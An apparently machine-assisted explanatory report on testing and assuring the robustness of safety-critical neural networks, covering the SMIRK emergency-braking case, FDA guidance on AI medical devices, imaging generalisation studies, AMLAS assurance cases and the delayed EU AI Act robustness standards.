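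The specification covers tests of the AI component alone, then of the AI system, and finally of the system's safety within the vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues list suitable methods, including statistical tests, added noise, gradient searches and cases designed by experts. They also describe a common safeguard, a simple conventional monitor that blocks unsafe outputs. In their battery example, the monitor uses voltage and temperature to prevent overheating. If the monitor cannot catch every dangerous error, the network itself must still meet some of the safety requirements.

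### Pedestrian detection, from hazard to test

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety argument for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The paper predates ISO/PAS 8800, so it combines a draft of ISO 21448 with AMLAS, a University of York procedure for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe.

SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does. SMIRK is limited to country roads in clear daylight, at speeds of up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in the requirements.

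**Hazards.** SMIRK could miss a pedestrian or brake for something else. Borg and colleagues consider both potentially fatal, but a driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses and can do nothing about sudden false braking. If both events had a severity of S3 and an exposure of E3, a missed pedestrian would be ASIL A (3 + 3 + 1) and false braking ASIL C (3 + 3 + 3). This reverses the priorities at the level crossing, where a false alarm only delays a train.

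**Properties.** The team set limits on misses, false detections and errors in position. They also limited repeated misses, because missing a pedestrian in several images in a row matters more than missing one in a single image. In 99% of sequences of five images, the network must miss the pedestrian no more than once. To meet the robustness requirements, the network must stay within the same numerical limits whatever the pedestrian's upright pose, size or appearance.

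**Data.** The simulator had eight human figures, and the team generated 616 scenarios for each, varying speed, direction and distance. They used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for the final verification, so that the network was not tested on figures used to develop it. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker), so they are weak evidence about people in general. The data requirements also include pedestrians standing still, but every figure in the scenarios moves at 1 to 4 metres per second.

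**Results.** Engineers who had not developed the network ran the verification.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

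Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets every requirement. In the last row, however, they compare the result with a limit of 3%, although the written requirement allows only 1%. The system meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. There may be a good reason for the change, but an assessor would need to see it.

The anomaly detector was necessary to meet the limit on false detections, but it raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved the construction worker. Each pedestrian figure appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so the system missed the worker in almost 9% of them, above the 7% limit. This problem is not visible in the overall miss rate of 3.2%, and the paper names children as the most difficult group. The problem is also worse than a 9% miss rate suggests, because once the detector has rejected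 an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the approach.

Some of the false detections were harmless. The tests count a detection as false if the network's box overlaps too little with the real outline, which often happens with distant children, but braking for those children would still be correct. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), which analyses 44 networks, recommends separating errors by their consequences and concentrating on pedestrians near the car.

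**Tests of the whole system.** The team used pairwise coverage to reduce 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 driving scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked immediately in all 25 and prevented 23 collisions. In one of the other two scenarios, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The network had made no mistake, so only a test of the whole car could reveal this limit. Only four scenarios involved the construction worker, too few to expose the problem with the anomaly detector.

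Real roads would be much harder for SMIRK than the simulator, which contains only scripted objects. The only objects there that could cause false braking were simple shapes such as cones and cubes, so the false-detection rate is a poor guide to how often SMIRK would brake for a poster or a shop-window dummy.

### Why open roads make perturbations hard to list

SMIRK's developers could list everything in its domain because they had built the domain themselves. On an open road, a vehicle can meet things its developers did not expect, such as a person in a costume, an unusual vehicle or a mattress falling off a van. ISO 21448 therefore distinguishes known hazardous scenarios, which engineers verify one by one, from unknown ones, which they try to discover during validation.

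More test driving is a slow way to find unknown hazards. If there were 1,000 kinds of rare hazard, and a car met each kind once in 10 million kilometres on average, it would meet a rare hazard about every 10,000 kilometres. A million kilometres of test driving would reveal only about 95 of the kinds. Even if engineers eliminated all 95, the car would meet one of the others about every 11,000 kilometres.

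Road conditions also change how far away the network must detect pedestrians. According to *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of infrared driving images, a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect pedestrians at least 50 metres away to brake in time. At that distance, a child one metre tall is only about 12 to 23 pixels high, depending on the camera. On a dry road, braking at 9 metres per second squared takes 43 metres, which leaves a quarter of a second to react. On a wet road, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 77 metres, so detection at 50 metres is too late, and rain also makes the pedestrian harder to see.

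*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* points out that a team's test data reflect many of its assumptions about the domain. If monitoring shows that an assumption is wrong, the team can change the system or restrict where it operates. A carmaker could, for example, switch off hands-free driving in heavy rain. Emergency braking is harder to restrict, because drivers may need it most in bad weather.

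### What the FDA asks of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI devices that could harm patients before they go on sale. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes the evidence a manufacturer should submit. The test data should be independent of the training data, for instance by coming from different hospitals. Manufacturers should report performance by patient subgroup (such as age, sex and ethnicity), clinical site and type of scanner, because a good overall score can hide a failure in one group, as it did in fog at the level crossing. HLC's *AI as health care* adds that developers should describe the model openly, address bias from the start and monitor performance after launch.

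The FDA has been slow to finalise the draft. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the draft on the B-list, which covers guidance the agency intends to publish as resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI guidance is also among the priorities for fiscal year 2027. Manufacturers should check whether a final version exists before they rely on the draft's wording.

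The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still need a new submission. Such a plan helps with a robustness assessment because the manufacturer sets the tests and thresholds before it has an updated network to defend.

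The FDA is also considering rules for generative AI and published a discussion paper in August (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's two criteria: how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. The first resembles the usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which do not account for the second.

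For medical devices, ISO 14971 covers risk management and IEC 62304 covers software. IEC 62304 has three safety classes: A if a failure cannot injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could cause a serious injury or death. In 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published ten principles of good machine-learning practice, which include using independent test data and assessing the person and the AI working together.

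### Eye scans on a new scanner

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) tests a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or only observation. The main hazard is that a patient with a treatable disease waits too long and loses vision.

The system's first network turns the scan into a map of tissues and fluid, and its second uses the map to recommend a referral. The researchers trained the first on 877 scans labelled by hand and the second on 14,884 scans. For 997 new patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the system got 5.5% of its recommendations wrong, about the same error rate as the best specialists in the study.

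The researchers then tested the networks on scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's scanner. The error rate rose to 46.6%, or 54 patients. The first network drew poor maps because the new images looked different, even though the eye diseases were the same. The researchers retrained this network with 152 marked-up scans from the new scanner and left the second unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients.

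The test result is a strong reason to name the permitted scanners in the domain. If the threshold were a drop of at most 2 percentage points, the original system would have failed by a wide margin. The retrained system's result is less certain, because it made 4 errors in 116 patients, which puts the one-sided 95% upper bound on its error rate at about 7.7%. A pre-agreed update plan could cover adding a scanner this way if it required a larger test and a repeat of the tests on the old scanner.

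### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

The eye study used a different scanner but only one hospital's patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested networks across hospitals. They trained one on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the network scores a patient with pneumonia higher than one without it. The area was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain because that set contained only about 40 cases of pneumonia.

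The higher score was partly misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from NIH. A program that recognised only the hospital would score about (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues found that networks could identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly. A network could use this shortcut to score well on a test set from the same two hospitals, so images from a new hospital are better evidence.

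The difference in prevalence would also affect precision. If a network detected 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly cleared 90% of other patients, 82% of its alarms would be correct at Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia but only 10% at the NIH's.

### Roads and clinics compared

A clinic can control imaging much more tightly than a road authority can control traffic, because a radiographer positions the patient, follows a set procedure and can repeat a blurred scan. But the clinic cannot choose which diseases its patients have, and a new referral policy can change the mix of diseases within weeks.

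A doctor usually has time to compare the network's output with symptoms and earlier scans, while a driver may have only a second to check it, or no time at all. Testers still need to measure how many of the network's errors the doctor catches, as with the signaller at the crossing.

| Step | Pedestrian emergency braking | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazards | The car hits a pedestrian, or brakes without cause | A patient goes untreated, or has unnecessary tests |
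| Grading | ASIL from severity, exposure and controllability | Risk management under ISO 14971, software class A to C |
| Domain | Roads, speeds, weather and light | Patients, disease, scanner models and scan settings |
| Hardest changes to anticipate | Rare objects, behaviour and combinations of conditions | New patient populations, prevalence and scanner updates |
| Properties | Detection early enough to brake, few false detections | Limits on missed disease and false alarms for each subgroup |
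| Test data | New people and places, with staged or simulated dangers | Patients from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Tests of the whole system | Simulated and real driving, including braking | Doctors reading images with and without the network |
| Who acts on the output | The car, with little or no time for the driver to intervene | Usually a doctor, who can order another test |
| Updates | New approval of the modified AI system before release | Pre-agreed plan, or a new submission if the change needs one |

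## Judging whether a finished assessment is enough

An assessor receives the resulting documents and has to decide whether the network may go into service. The assessor may work for a regulator, an independent test laboratory or the railway that is buying the network. The assessor can accept the evidence, reject it, or accept it for a narrower use, such as daylight only.

### The records to expect

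| Record | What it should contain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The domain, the perturbations and what the system does after each output | A hazard from the safety analysis is missing |
| Properties | Each property, its bounds, the reason for them and the scope entry it came from | A scope entry has no property |
| Thresholds | Each value, the reason for it, its date, who approved it and every later change | The date is later than the first test run |
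| Data provenance | How the team recorded, selected, altered and labelled each dataset, and who could see it | Developers had access to the test data |
| Test log | Every run, with the network version, hardware and settings | The results belong to a different version from the one on sale |
| Failures | Each failed input, its conditions, the cause and the response | There is a failure rate but no list of failures |
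| Decision | Who accepted the network, for which uses, and what would reopen the question | It reads "passed", with no conditions |

It is quick to check whether a limit was approved before the first test run. Suppose the railway approved an 8% limit on missed people in fog on 20 May, but the log shows a first run on 12 May with a result of 7.1%. If the April version of the protocol had a limit of 6%, the supplier needs to explain why a higher limit was approved after a result that would have failed the earlier one.

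The log must include every run because a supplier could otherwise keep testing until a network passes. Suppose a network exactly at the limit has a one in twenty chance of passing. If a supplier tests ten such networks, each on fresh data, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a report on that network alone would look sound.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) also requires a record of how the team kept the verification data from the developers. Developers who can see these data may work around particular samples instead of improving the network in general. The more critical the network, the more independent its testers should be, and they may need to come from a different organisation.

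### Joining the records into an argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It adds the reasoning missing from even complete records, such as how a miss rate on some images relates to the safety of people on a railway.

AMLAS, the University of York method that SMIRK's developers used, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It assigns letters to 34 items, from A for the system's safety requirements to HH for the deployment argument. Six of the items are templates, one per stage, that set out the claims a supplier must support. For the crossing, the completed templates would give roughly this argument:

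1. At the crossing described in the scope, the network meets the safety requirements that the railway's engineers assigned to it.
2. Measurable requirements, such as "misses at most 2% of people on the crossing at night", capture everything that matters in the original ones. The evidence is an expert review or a simulation.
3. The trained network meets every measurable requirement for performance and robustness. The evidence is tests, proofs or both.
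4. The data and the training process were good enough.
5. The network still meets the requirements once it is installed.

The main claim depends on all four of the others. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four, and their doubts about them are unrelated, they should be only about 81% sure of the main claim (0.95⁴).

The argument also depends on the railway's engineers having assigned the right requirements. AMLAS leaves the evidence for this to the whole system's safety case. The York team has separate guidance, called SACE, for that case. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes it.

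AMLAS leaves two further claims undeveloped. The first, that the test computer is sufficiently like the installed one, can fail because of quantisation. The second, that the mathematical model behind a proof behaves like the trained network, can fail because of rounding. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence on both. Hawkins and colleagues also require a written justification that a formal property represents the safety requirement.

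Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that AMLAS has been used in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. This is evidence that teams can apply the method, but it does not show how often the method exposes a bad network. The SMIRK case is more informative. The limit on repeated misses in its results was looser than the required one. AMLAS did not prevent this mismatch, but an outsider could find it because the developers had published both figures.

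### Finding the weak link

Suppose the supplier submits such a case for automatic release at night, in which the network may miss at most 2% of people. All the figures here are invented. In 3,000 night images of people on the crossing, the network misses 39, or 1.3%, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.7%. The railway approved the limit two months before the first run, the developers never saw the images, and the tests ran on the installed hardware.

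For each claim in the argument, the assessor asks how it could be false even if its evidence is accurate. The test result could be misleading if the images left out people who are hard for the network to detect, so the assessor compares the scope with the test data. The scope includes people who have fallen, but none of the 3,000 images shows one. According to the data record, this is because the recorder saved an image only when something moved.

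Each document was accurate, and an assessor who read them separately could have approved them all. The gap appears only when someone compares the scope with how the team collected the images.

At the assessor's request, the supplier stages 300 night scenes with volunteers lying still on a closed track. The network misses the person in 66 scenes, or 22%. If 1 in 50 people on the crossing at night has fallen, the overall miss rate is only about 1.7% (0.98 × 1.3% + 0.02 × 22%). The original requirement averages over everyone, so it would hide this problem, even though a fallen person is the least able to get out of the way.

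The assessor rejects automatic release at night and asks for a separate limit for people who are not moving. The daytime images came from the same recorder, so automatic release during the day also has to wait for staged tests.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, an assessor may also have to judge whether a network complies with the AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems that keep learning also need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the article sets no metrics or thresholds.

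The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. These standards are voluntary, but a supplier that uses other methods has to show that those methods are adequate.

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the current dates are:

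- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I

The EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 does not apply Article 15 directly to cars, aircraft or railway systems. Instead, the EU adds the article's requirements to each industry's own rules, as EASA's 2025 proposal does for aviation. Assessors should check the amended Act for the rules that apply to a particular product.

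### The European robustness standard

In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness as one of the standards' subjects. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, then announced exceptional measures to speed up the work (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). By October 2026, they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

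The robustness standard has a new number. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described prEN 18229-2 as a draft on accuracy and robustness that was about to go to the Commission for review. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on transparency and showed no part on robustness. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, robustness became a separate project, Part 5, on 4 August 2026.

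Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a non-binding *Robustness guideline* to help suppliers until the harmonised standards are ready. The guideline uses the old number, prEN 18229-2, for the draft on accuracy and robustness. A supplier that claims to follow prEN 18229-2 could therefore mean either the old robustness draft or the current draft on transparency.

Part 5 starts only 16 months before the first application date. The committee can presumably reuse much of the earlier draft, but a public enquiry and a vote are still to come. The quality management standard failed its first vote and received 1,288 comments, so a further delay would not be surprising.

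ISO/IEC 24029 is a separate international series that covers only neural networks, while the European framework covers AI systems in general. Tamponi and colleagues reported in 2025 that Europe had adopted Part 1 but not Part 2. Adoption alone does not make Part 1 a harmonised standard under the Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. A supplier can still use methods from the series as evidence under Article 15. Standards projects are confidential while committees work on them, so outsiders cannot yet tell how closely the European standard will follow ISO/IEC 24029.

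### General or domain-specific standards

Even when Part 5 is finished, an assessor may find little in it about level crossings. Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards leave providers too much to interpret, which could lead to superficial compliance. They point out that the Commission's request calls for verifiable specifications. A standard that cannot cover every purpose should at least offer a range of technical options and guidance on applying them.

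In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) favours a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It also expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses, and says this combination is difficult to achieve.

Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers instead. A general standard would set out principles and shared terms. Standards for each field would list the perturbations relevant to the use case, data and model, along with their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would also maintain a shared repository of recommended methods and their limitations, and companies could add new methods and experiences. It would also include suitable benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by public authorities.

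There is also a good case for general standards. They give different industries common terms, which matters because EASA and ISO/IEC already use "robustness" differently. They cover new uses immediately, whereas a committee might need years to write a standard for each one. They also go out of date more slowly. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, but the rule that a supplier must justify its threshold before the test will still make sense when today's search methods are outdated.

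A domain-specific standard could not set many of the thresholds either. The limit for the crossing depended on its 73 occupied requests a year. A crossing with 730 would fall under the same standard but need a limit ten times as strict. This is a good reason for ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 to leave the values to the organisation.

Domain-specific standards can also lag behind general ones. In 2024, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* found that the car industry's AI safety standards covered data and the life cycle less than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800 has since introduced a full life cycle for datasets, so the gap has at least partly closed.

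The two positions are compatible, since Tamponi and colleagues keep a general layer. The car industry already has something similar, because ISO/PAS 8800 refers readers to Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029. Domain-specific standards seem most useful for listing perturbations. If a list for level crossings had included people lying still, the supplier in the night-time case could have found the gap before testing. But suppliers might treat such a list as complete, so it should be a minimum, and suppliers should also have to look for other perturbations.

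The repository is harder to judge because so far it is only a proposal. Companies have little reason to publish their failures. A supplier could also recommend a method because its own product does well on it, so someone independent would need to check the entries.

### Paid access to standards

Copyright restricts access to most of these standards, and readers usually have to buy them, although AMLAS is free to read. The draft of Part 3 also relies on three other ISO/IEC standards for some of its requirements. The cost is small for a company that spends months on testing, but it can discourage researchers and the public from checking a supplier's claims. Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often use other definitions of robustness because the standards are not publicly available.

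In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. ISO/IEC 24029 is not harmonised under the AI Act, so the ruling does not make it free.

People outside the committees also have little influence over the drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that stakeholders in member countries can comment during the public enquiry, even if they do not belong to a standards body. By then the committee has made many of the main choices. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for the Commission to make this process more open.

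Suppliers can reduce the problem by restating each requirement in their own words beside the evidence for it. A reader without the standard can then at least judge whether the evidence supports the requirement as restated.

### Whether assessors would agree

Nobody appears to have published a study in which independent assessors judged the robustness of the same neural network, so how often assessors would agree is unknown.

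The closest evidence comes from a study by Krause and others, cited by Hawkins and colleagues, in which three retinal specialists supplied the correct answers for testing a network. The same network made 30% fewer errors when the same specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. If its error rate were 5% with majority vote, it would be 3.5% with adjudication, so the network would meet a 4% limit only with adjudication.

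Assessors can also disagree when the labels are the same, for instance if one compares the measured failure rate with the limit and another compares the upper bound on that rate. A more precise standard could remove this disagreement, but assessors would still have to judge whether artificial fog is realistic enough or an adversarial search is strong enough.

Researchers could measure agreement by giving several assessors the same set of folders. The percentage of matching verdicts would be misleading on its own. If two assessors each accept 80% of the folders, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is

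(0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Assessors may also agree because they have all missed the same fault, so the researchers should plant known faults in some of the folders. If each assessor finds 70% of the faults and their misses are independent, two assessors would together find 91%. Until such studies exist, a railway buying a safety-critical neural network has good reason to pay for a second assessor, who should reach a verdict before seeing the first assessor's report.
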